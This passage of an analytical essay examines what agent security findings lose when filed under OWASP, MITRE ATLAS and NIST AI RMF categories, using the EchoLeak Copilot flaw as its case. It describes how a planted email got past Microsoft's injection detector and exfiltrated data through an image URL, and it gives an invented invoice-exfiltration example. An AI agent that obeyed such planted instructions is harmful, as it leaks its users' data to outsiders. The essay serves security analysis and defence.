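# What is lost when agent security findings are translated into compliance taxonomies

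## What are agent security findings, and which frameworks are they translated into?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a shell that runs code. Agent security findings are reported results about how these systems fail, including the conditions, frequency and consequences of failure. Researchers, security companies and the victims of incidents produce them. Many of the people who have to act on the findings (auditors, buyers, compliance officers, regulators) see them as entries in a shared framework. For example, a detailed account of how one agent emailed a company's invoices to a stranger becomes the label "prompt injection" or a row in a table of controls.

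A framework becomes a compliance taxonomy when organisations use its categories, techniques or outcomes to show others that they have addressed their risks, even if its writers had another purpose, such as teaching developers. For agents, organisations mainly use four frameworks. Two are Top 10 lists of risks from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project). The third is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods, and the fourth is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which outlines how an organisation should manage risk. A finding has to be restated in a different way to fit each one.

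### Agents and the evidence about them

An AI agent takes actions, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Given a complaint about a late delivery, an agent might read the correspondence, look up the order, write to the supplier and issue a refund, with no human reviewing the steps in between. The working definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, covers systems that take in information from an environment and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". Such a system typically combines at least one generative model with scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools, and it may contain several sub-agents. An agent can therefore fail in places that a simple chatbot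 doesn't have: its permissions, its tools, its stored memory and messages from other agents.

Evidence about these failures comes from controlled tests, red-team exercises and incidents. In a controlled test, researchers give an agent the same tasks many times in a simulated environment and count the failures. The resulting failure rate applies only to the conditions they built. In a red-team exercise, people authorised and paid to attack the system try whatever they think might work. This can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happens, but it seldom shows how common the failure would be in ordinary use. Incidents involve real deployments and real harm, but they can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody knows how many similar agents met the same conditions and behaved well.

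An incident need not involve an attacker. NIST's bulletin on its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, counts attacks on these systems as incidents, and also harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.)

The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text in an agent's input that makes it follow their instructions instead of its operator's. It works because a language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as text through the same channel, and has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. Indirect prompt injection is the greater worry for agents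 because the text arrives in content the agent reads while working, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent.

Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under stated test conditions. In an invented example, a tester plants a line in one email asking for the latest invoice to be sent to an outside address, then asks an email agent to summarise the inbox. Over 100 runs the agent sends the invoice 12 times, so the attack success rate is 12%. That figure applies only to this agent, with these tools and this wording of the attack, and it assumes a single attempt. If an attacker can send ten such emails, and each has an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. A reader who sees this weakness labelled only as "prompt injection" cannot work out either number.

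### The OWASP lists

OWASP is a non-profit foundation long known for its Top 10 list of security risks in web applications. A similar list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers software built on large language models. Its first edition came out in 2023, the second (which OWASP calls the 2025 edition) in November 2024, and the third in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the list's intended readers as developers, data scientists and security professionals who need to decide what to fix first. The 2026 order below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

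| Rank | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
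| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Nine of the ten category names are the same in both editions. The exception is hidden context exposure, which, judging by its name, seems to be a broader version of system prompt leakage, the disclosure of an operator's confidential instructions to the model. Most of the changes are to the order of the list. For example, excessive agency moved up. OWASP uses this category for harm that arises because an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

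OWASP has numbered its entries by rank, so changes in the order affect record-keeping as well as priorities. Excessive agency was LLM08 in the 2023 edition and LLM06 in the 2025 edition, and it now ranks third. An audit document that cites "LLM06" without a year is therefore ambiguous.

According to *The hardest AI security problems…* (Constantin, 2026), the 2026 edition is the first to count recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents make up a quarter of the ranking, and practitioner consensus makes up the rest. Steve Wilson, chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, led the work with Rock Lambros. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of security experts and adds architects and chief information security officers to the intended audience. The new edition also maps its entries to NIST's work, ATLAS, the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses and OWASP's own list for agents, so OWASP now publishes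 part of the translation itself.

That list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, appeared in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by three of the project's leaders, explain that the earlier list had already covered excessive agency but that agents needed a deeper treatment. The entries run from ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative:

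- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack:** hidden or hostile text redirects the agent towards an attacker's aim.
- **ASI02, Tool Misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool in a destructive way.
- **ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse:** leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope.
- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities:** someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running.
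- **ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution:** instructions in plain language end with the agent running code that nobody meant it to run.
- **ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning:** planted content stays in the agent's memory and alters its behaviour long afterwards.
- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** forged messages misdirect a group of agents.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures:** a false signal spreads through automated pipelines and does more damage at each stage.
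- **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation:** confident, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions.
- **ASI10, Rogue Agents:** an agent shows misalignment, concealment or self-directed action.

The entries describe different kinds of things. Goal hijack is an attacker's action, a cascading failure is a way damage spreads, and human-agent trust is a weakness on the human side. One event can easily involve several of them. This is a minor problem in a list meant to make developers think of risks they might have missed, but it is awkward when someone must file each event under exactly one heading.

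Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example for most entries. Under goal hijack, they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made a workplace assistant leak data. They present the list as a response to experience rather than theory. The examples show that such failures can occur, but the post does not include rates.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Security teams know it best for ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks. MITRE's ATLAS applies the same design to AI. A tactic is what the adversary is trying to achieve at some stage of an attack, such as getting data out of the system. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes mitigations, which are defensive measures, and case studies that describe particular attacks as sequences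 of techniques. ATLAS has no ranking. It is most useful to defenders who want to know what an attacker might do next.

A case study can keep much of what a one-word label loses, especially the order of events. But it does so only for attacks, because every tactic and technique is defined in terms of an adversary.

Industry supplies much of the content of MITRE ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, for contributing to a project that began in 2024. The project, which had threats to agents as one focus, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies to the catalogue. A new filter separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which roughly indicates how established a technique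 is but not how often it works.

MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so any count of its entries goes out of date quickly. Frequent releases help defenders but make mappings harder to audit. A company that mapped its findings to ATLAS in January may have filed an attack under the nearest available technique, before MITRE added a better match in March. Unless the mapping names the release, a later reader cannot tell whether the company chose poorly or the better technique did not exist yet.

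### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, usually shortened to AI RMF, in January 2023, before agents were in wide use. It is a process framework for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It has no list of attacks. Instead NIST sets out outcomes that an organisation should reach, under four functions which Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a consultancy's manual for banks and insurers, glosses in roughly these terms:

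- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and decide how much risk to tolerate.
- **Map:** establish the context of a system and its possible impacts before building or buying it.
- **Measure:** test and evaluate the risks, with numbers and with qualitative judgement.
- **Manage:** treat the risks in order of priority, keep watching and respond when something goes wrong.

An organisation could use the invented 12% result under all four. It might record under Map that the agent reads mail from strangers, repeat the test under Measure, stop the agent from sending attachments under Manage, and name the person responsible for that decision under Govern. But none of the four requires it to record the 12% figure. The outcomes are general enough to apply to a credit-scoring model as well as an email agent, and the organisation could truthfully say "we test our systems for security" both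 before and after the finding.

NIST announces on its web page for *AI RMF 1.0* that an updated version of the framework is in progress. The page also lists changes that the White House requested in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which would remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns agents. NIST had not renamed the framework as of 30 September 2026, when it updated its main topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which has a new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" in its menu.

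### How voluntary frameworks become compliance evidence

None of the four has the force of law. OWASP's lists are community guidance, ATLAS is a reference work, and *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, classes the NIST document as voluntary and non-binding. Even in finance, where supervision is close, no regulator has adopted it as a rule, according to the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts. The consultancy still recommends it as a "common spine" that lets a company answer several supervisors with one programme. This explains much of the appeal, since a company facing many overlapping questions wants to prepare one set of answers.

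Procurement creates some of the demand. A company that buys an agent usually cannot inspect the model or repeat the supplier's tests, but it can ask several suppliers whether they have addressed the OWASP Top 10 and compare their replies. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, from a seller of compliance software, describes security teams using the lists to test systems, define controls and document risk "for auditors and boards". Of these uses, only testing requires anyone to attack an agent. OWASP encouraged the wider role by launching its list for agents with an "adoption challenge" that offers organisations recognition and certification.

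Audits add a further step, because auditors work through controls, which are specific measures whose existence they can verify, and somebody has to connect the framework to those controls. A table that links the entries of one framework to those of another is called a crosswalk. For example, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links AI RMF outcomes to numbered controls. The first outcome, GOVERN 1.0, "intersects with" the control GOV-02, meaning that the two partly overlap, and is a "subset of" the control AAT-01, meaning that the control covers all of it. The first link has a strength score of 8 and the second has a score of 10. A company that already holds evidence for AAT-01 can then claim the NIST outcome as well, without running a new test on any agent. This is efficient, and it is probably sound for policies and job descriptions. It is much weaker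 for claims about how an agent behaves under attack, because the score describes how closely two texts match.

Vendors also use these labels in their reports and products. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are among those that reference or embed OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats. Other vendors build their own frameworks on existing ones. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) review ATLAS, OWASP and a NIST taxonomy of attacks, find each partial, and propose a replacement with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. They discuss how it connects to regulation but include a disclaimer that users must assess their own compliance with the law. A customer who reads a report organised this way may be seeing a test result that has been translated twice.

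The frameworks draw on overlapping groups of experts. The review board for OWASP's agent list included a NIST scientist, two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, and staff of Cisco and Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft also contributes to ATLAS. Their involvement brings expertise and helps keep the vocabularies compatible, but the overlap also makes agreement between the frameworks weaker evidence than it looks.

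Lawyers and officials can give voluntary texts more weight than their writers claimed. NIST has drafted a separate AI profile for its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns clients in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) that this draft could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The firm sells advice on the subject, but the reasoning behind its prediction is plausible, because after a breach someone will ask what a careful company would have done, and a published government document is an obvious place to look.

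Officials also write their own guides. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI and agents, with sections on testing, internal audit and documentation. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the guidance creates no new legal duties and prescribes no method of record-keeping. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed and decided, and of what the system itself did. A company benefits from having documents to show even where no statute requires them. A completed crosswalk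 may not be the right document, however, because it contains no account of any particular event.

### From "AI" to "SI"

Recent US government documents use "super intelligence" where readers would expect "artificial intelligence", because an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to make the substitution (White House, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*). The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

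The new name covers the same systems as the old one. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. That would seem to include spam filters. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice to research applicants, reproduces the definition but replaces "artificial" with "Super" in square brackets. An "SI agent" in a NIST document of October 2026 is therefore an AI agent. The term doesn't indicate how capable the agent is, although in the technology industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

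Statutes and many other texts still use the term "artificial intelligence". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department's instructions to its staff preserve legal language and historical records. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found it alongside "super intelligence" on the websites of several federal departments.

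This causes practical problems for anyone who maintains a crosswalk. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, written for privacy and governance professionals, describes the change as a terminology challenge that leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. Some document numbers have changed too. In 2025, Cisco's researchers referred to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as NIST AI 100-2. The draft that NIST (2026) released for comment on 9 November is numbered SP 2400-102 and concentrates on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems". A search for "AI agent" could miss the draft, and a table that cites the old number points to an edition written before that change of focus.

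## What happens to a finding when it is mapped to a framework?

Someone maps a finding by picking the framework entry that fits it best and then, usually, following a crosswalk from that entry to a list of controls. That person may have the full technical report, but the people who read the result often have only the entry. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider steal company data by sending one email. It is a good example of this process because its discoverers published a long account of it and several organisations have since classified it.

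### What the researchers found

Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's Office applications. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the start-up Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. According to a timeline compiled from public sources in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

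Copilot answers an employee's question by searching that person's mail, files and chats and passing what it finds to a language model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email containing instructions for the model. The email got past Microsoft's prompt injection detector because it read as if the instructions were meant for the human recipient. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The model then followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information it could see into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the data out when it automatically tried to load the image. Microsoft had two further defences that should have prevented this, a filter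 for outside links and a rule limiting which sites the browser could contact. The researchers got around both, the second by relaying the request through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed.

Fortune (2025) reported EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything, but the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The attack still depends on the victim using Copilot, which Reddy and Gujral assume the employee does at least occasionally. An attacker could improve the odds of success by making the email relevant to many likely questions. Ravia found that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate, so those who later classified EchoLeak had none to preserve.

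The possible harm was large, since anything in the material Copilot was working with could leak, including chat history and retrieved files. Apparently no harm occurred, as Microsoft confirmed to the researchers that no customers were affected.

Even the most detailed accounts leave it unclear whether customers could have protected themselves, which a company would want to know when setting up Copilot. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options, which may explain the discrepancy.

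### One finding under many labels

The CVE record was the first translation. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record in a European vulnerability database, reduces the attack to one sentence about "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Structured fields add that the attacker needs no account and that no exploitation is known. The affected-version field contains only a dash. That is reasonable for a service that Microsoft hosts and updates itself, but a customer can't use the field to check whether it was exposed last April.

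Even this short record has changed. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed the weakness as CWE-77, command injection. The current record lists CWE-74, a broader category for injection of any kind. The flaw had already been fixed by August, and the researchers had not revised their account of how it worked, but a company that counts its vulnerabilities by weakness type would now count one fewer command injection.

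Classifications of EchoLeak under the OWASP lists differ more. In their launch post for the agent list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as the example for one entry, ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack). OWASP's incident log, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, lists it under ASI01, ASI02 (Tool Misuse) and ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning). Ravia, using the list for LLM applications, thinks it fits LLM01 (Prompt Injection), LLM02 and LLM04, but LLM01 best. Reddy and Gujral break the attack into six steps and map them to five categories of that list's 2023 edition, which uses an older numbering.

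I don't think any of these classifications is plainly mistaken.

The mappings differ because Sotiropoulos and colleagues label how the attack begins, while Reddy and Gujral label everything that goes wrong during it. OWASP's lists contain no rule for choosing between these approaches.

In MITRE ATLAS, the finding fits most naturally under AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection. This entry preserves the route of the attack, which "prompt injection" alone doesn't. Other techniques could describe the theft, and a case study could put the techniques in order. ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity grade, which reflects the level of evidence behind its use, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). These grades aren't specific to Copilot. The lowest, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "demonstrated" and "realized" are higher.

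Technique labels can also introduce errors. The security vendor Aviatrix lists EchoLeak as "exploited in the wild" and tags it with "User Execution: Malicious Link", a technique that depends on the victim clicking a link. The CVE record contradicts both claims. A company relying on the vendor's version might train its staff to avoid suspicious links, which would not have stopped EchoLeak.

In the NIST AI RMF, the closest outcome is probably MEASURE 2.7, which calls for an organisation to evaluate and document the security and resilience of its system. A developer could use a full report on an attack like EchoLeak as evidence for it, but someone who sees only that the outcome was met learns only that an evaluation took place.

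The table compares what a reader can recover from each version. A dash means that the entry itself has no such information.

| Fact | Researchers' accounts | CVE record | OWASP incident log | ATLAS technique | AI RMF outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Employee uses Copilot, which retrieves an outsider's email | Remote attacker, low complexity | An email | Instructions arrive in content the model reads | — |
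| User involvement | Ordinary use of Copilot, no click | None | Zero-click | — | — |
| Permissions | Copilot can read the employee's mail, files and chats | Attacker needs no account | Copilot leaks data outside its intended scope | — | — |
| Affected version | Hosted service before the May 2025 fix | "-", hosted service | Copilot, no version | — | — |
| Harm | Any data in Copilot's context could leak, no customers affected | High loss of confidentiality, no known exploitation | Possible leak of emails, files and chat logs | — | — |
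| Fix | Microsoft's servers, no customer action | Official fix available | — | General mitigations only | — |

The OWASP log preserves a fair amount of detail because it includes a one-sentence description and links to Microsoft's advisory and the researchers' report. If a compliance table keeps only "ASI01", most of the detail in the OWASP column is lost too. The table then records only the risk's name from OWASP, the attacker's method from ATLAS, and evidence from the AI RMF that somebody carried out a test. Each can be the right thing to keep for some purpose, but none is enough to reconstruct the finding.

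### Automated mapping

People made most of the classifications above by reading about the attack, but software increasingly does this work. OWASP released a crosswalk for this purpose on 1 September 2026. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, NIST's work and the EU AI Act. That makes up to 1,275 pairs of vulnerability and framework, more than a compliance team would want to work out for itself. OWASP offers the crosswalk as a way to find relevant controls, assess gaps and turn its guidance into compliance programmes.

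The crosswalk starts from a listed vulnerability, so somebody must first label the finding as one. *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, an earlier project by Guilherme Junior and apparently the forerunner of OWASP's, explains that each file shows which controls from a given framework address a given vulnerability. EchoLeak and a clumsy attempt to make a chatbot swear could both be labeled LLM01, and both would then map to the same controls. The table has no input for the agent's permissions or the route by which data left.

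Guilherme Junior's web application also lets a company select the frameworks it implements and see its gaps "in 60 seconds". It distinguishes three levels of evidence. The lowest is a self-assessment by checkbox, which it marks as unvalidated, and the highest requires tool outputs or compliance reports that support at least 20 entries. This distinction is sensible, provided it stays attached to the score, including when users share their score card on LinkedIn, as the application invites them to do.

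Other products begin with actual attacks. Dreadnode sells software for red-team exercises on AI systems. According to its documentation, *Compliance*, each component that generates a type of attack has a preset list of framework entries, and the software applies that list to every finding the component produces. For example, an attack that tries to extract a system prompt yields findings tagged LLM07:2025, direct prompt injection in ATLAS, and simply "MEASURE" in the AI RMF, which is a whole function of that framework.

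Presetting the tags makes them consistent, but it also repeats any mistake in the list. Dreadnode describes ASI04 as insecure data handling and ASI05 as insecure output handling, but in OWASP's published list they are supply chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution. An auditor who receives only the numbers would look for the wrong problem.

Dreadnode also displays "coverage", the percentage of a framework's categories that the exercise tested. This is easy to misread as a safety score, but it depends only on which categories the tester chose, not on how the agent performed. Suppose a tester launches 50 attacks on an agent in each of OWASP's ten categories. Coverage is 100% whether all 500 attacks succeed or all 500 fail. A second agent, tested in only one category, has coverage of 10% even if it resists every attack.

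Dreadnode uses coverage mainly to show where more testing is needed, and it advises customers to also consider attack success rates before deploying a model. In its example, testing one category out of six gives 17% coverage of the OWASP list, but that list has ten categories, and the documentation does not explain the six. It also suggests exporting the compliance data as evidence of adversarial testing. The data can support that claim, but a regulator or customer may take it as evidence of more.

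HackerOne, which organises outside researchers to look for security flaws, has added similar mappings to its reports. Gautam concedes in *Advancing AI Red Teaming* that forcing a prompt injection that spreads through several tools into an older web-security category "loses critical context about how the system actually failed". HackerOne therefore uses OWASP's newer lists and cross-references accepted findings automatically, but warns that the resulting report is not a certification. Because the mapping is in the same report as the finding, an auditor who receives the whole report can still read the original finding, which is an advantage over a spreadsheet of labels.

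Checking these mappings by hand is becoming impractical. The index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* holds more than 7,000 incidents, each mapped to both OWASP lists, the AI RMF and ATLAS. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends testing machine-made control mappings on a sample of perhaps 20 to 30 controls and comparing them with experts' choices. Agreement is measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If three analysts reach only 0.65 among themselves, it makes little sense to demand 0.90 from a language model. The varied labels for EchoLeak suggest that human agreement may be modest. But even if experts agreed perfectly and all chose "prompt injection" for EchoLeak, the label would still omit how the data got out.

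### Four ways to lose a finding

It helps to separate four kinds of loss, since each needs a different repair.

A finding counts as *dropped* if no entry in the framework covers how the failure happened, even if someone files it under the nearest heading. For example, ATLAS has no fitting technique for an agent that deletes a database with no attacker involved, even if an analyst finds one with a similar result. EchoLeak has fitting entries in both ATLAS and the OWASP lists.

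Findings count as *merged* if they need different remedies but receive the same label. Two emails that exploit EchoLeak with different wording don't count as merged, even under one label, because the same fix stops both. EchoLeak and an agent that emails invoices to a stranger may both be labeled "prompt injection", but the first calls for limits on what the browser loads and the second for limits on whom the agent can write to. Mapping to the AI RMF merges far more findings, because nearly any security test can support the same outcome.

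A finding is *split* when the steps of one connected failure are placed under several labels. Reddy and Gujral split EchoLeak across five OWASP categories, but they keep the steps in order in one table, so the reader can easily rejoin them. The split causes problems when the labels go to different teams, or when an analyst adds them up and counts one attack as five.

A failure is *misweighted* if its rank or severity label doesn't match its measured frequency and harm. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, "critical", while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, "high". The two scorers agreed on most of the fields behind the scores, but disagreed about whether the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component and whether it lets the attacker alter data. EchoLeak has no published success rate and no known victims, so there isn't enough evidence to call it misweighted under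 either score.

Several of these losses can affect the same finding. For example, an analyst might split an attack into steps and then merge each step with unrelated failures.

### When does a loss matter?

Information theory can measure how much information a set of labels discards. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an engineer is equally likely to be looking at any of eight findings, identifying the right one takes three such questions, so the full description carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

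Now suppose a framework sorts the eight into three labels, which hold four, three and one of them. The information in a label is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the chance of each label:

(4/8 × log₂ 2) + (3/8 × log₂ 8/3) + (1/8 × log₂ 8) ≈ 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.38 ≈ 1.41 bits

The other 1.59 bits are lost. A crosswalk can't restore them, even if it links each label to 25 frameworks, because it gives the same output for every finding under a label.

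Still, 1.59 bits is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose one repair fixes all four findings under the first label. The engineer then doesn't need to know which of the four is present. Under the second label, two findings need repair X and one needs repair Y. An engineer who sees only the label and can make only one repair will choose X and be wrong a third of the time. The third label covers a single finding, so it causes no confusion. The engineer therefore chooses wrongly for one of the eight findings. If a wrong repair leads to $80,000 of damage, the translation costs an average of $10,000 per finding. All of that cost comes from the second label, although the first discards more information.

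The size of the harm can also change the choice. If the finding that needs Y would cause $500,000 of damage and the other two still $80,000 each, Y becomes the better choice for that label, even though X suits more of the findings. The engineer would now leave $160,000 of damage unprevented across the eight findings, or $20,000 per finding. To choose this way, the engineer needs to know how common and how harmful the findings are, which the label alone doesn't provide.

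The added harm from a translation is the expected harm when the reader picks the best remedy for each label, minus the expected harm when the reader picks the best remedy for each finding. It is zero if each label has one remedy that is best for every finding under it. The test for the losses examined from here on is therefore whether the missing fact would change the best remedy. A remedy is anything the reader could decide to do, such as patching software, removing a permission, refusing a purchase, or opening an inspection.

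What the EchoLeak finding loses when it is mapped to a framework depends on who reads it. For a Copilot customer reading about it in June 2025, the essential fact was that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and there was nothing to install. A customer who saw only "prompt injection, critical" could have spent a week responding to a flaw that was already fixed.

A company building a similar assistant needs much more than the label "prompt injection". From the label alone, it might reasonably conclude that it should buy a better detector for malicious instructions. Microsoft had such a detector, and the researchers got past it by rewording an email. Willison explains that such thefts become possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would break the attack. Reddy and Gujral also expect that strict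 limits on what the browser may load would stop the automatic leak, although they based this on public accounts and ran no experiments.

Ravia concludes that frameworks need finer categories, and compares the case with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they could develop a specific defence called the stack canary, a value that the program checks for signs of tampering. Ravia wants "LLM scope violation" to play a similar role. Aim Labs coined the term for untrusted text that makes a model draw on trusted data. Aim also built a product to prevent scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the category. The comparison is still fair, because the narrower name directs engineers to the boundary between untrusted and trusted data, which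 the term "prompt injection" leaves out.

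## How many known agent threats do the frameworks cover?

EchoLeak was an easy case in one respect, because the OWASP lists and ATLAS already had entries that fitted it. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compiled 193 threats and checked each one against 16 frameworks to see how often a framework has no fitting entry. They belong to Crew Scaler, a US group awaiting non-profit status, and wrote the study in response to a NIST request for information. By their count, OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative covers 65.3% of the threats, MITRE ATLAS 52.8% and the NIST AI RMF 48.7%.

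The broad ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. Each percentage depends on which threats went on the list and how much guidance counts as coverage, and other reasonable choices would have produced very different numbers.

### What the researchers counted

The threats concern multi-agent systems, in which several agents share memory, exchange messages and delegate work to one another. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the threats into nine categories and scored each framework on each threat from 1 to 3, where 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. A threat counts as covered if the framework scores 2 or above on it.

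The table gives seven of the 16 results. The last column, partly worked out from the researchers' other figures, counts only direct mitigations.

| Framework | Score 2 or 3 | Score 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| CDAO Generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST AI RMF | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| GAO AI Accountability Framework | 40.9% | 0% |
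| DIU Responsible AI Guidelines | 6.2% | 0% |

ATLAS ranks fourth in the first column and second in the other. The CDAO toolkit, from the US Defense Department's AI office, and ATFAA-SHIELD, by two researchers at Amazon Web Services, lose nearly all their coverage under the stricter rule. The framework from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, loses all of its coverage. Nguyen and colleagues note that it contains no specific technical controls. An organisation could therefore follow it fully and have nothing in place that would stop an attack. It reaches 40.9% under the looser rule because general duties such as monitoring and human supervision have some bearing on 79 of the threats.

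Two of the scores in the table also cover more than one document. The OWASP score is for five documents together, including a threat taxonomy and a set of security controls, so the 65.3% doesn't apply to a company that works only from the Top 10 list. The NIST score is for the AI RMF together with AI 100-2, a separate taxonomy of attacks. Most of the specific coverage comes from AI 100-2, which lists threats such as poisoned document stores, so the AI RMF alone would presumably score lower.

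Non-determinism had the lowest average score across all the frameworks, 1.231 on a scale that starts at 1. Non-determinism means an agent may act differently when given the same task twice, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. Data leakage was next lowest at 1.340. Besides attacks like EchoLeak, this category includes more exotic routes, such as leaks through GPU memory or the timing of a planner's computations, which may explain the low score.

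Five threats scored 1 in every framework:

- exploitation of efficiency optimisation and resource limits
- data leakage through the planning state of Monte Carlo tree search, in which a planner samples many possible sequences of actions before choosing one
- non-determinism in the same kind of planning
- non-determinism in hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a task into smaller ones using a library of methods
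- "other" multi-agent trust exploitation risks

A score of 1 means that guidance is missing, but it doesn't measure how often the threat occurs or how much harm it does. The scores therefore don't support Nguyen and colleagues' claim that these five threats most urgently need new guidance. Three of the five concern two specialised planning methods, and the last is a leftover category that no framework could be expected to name.

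### Where the threats came from

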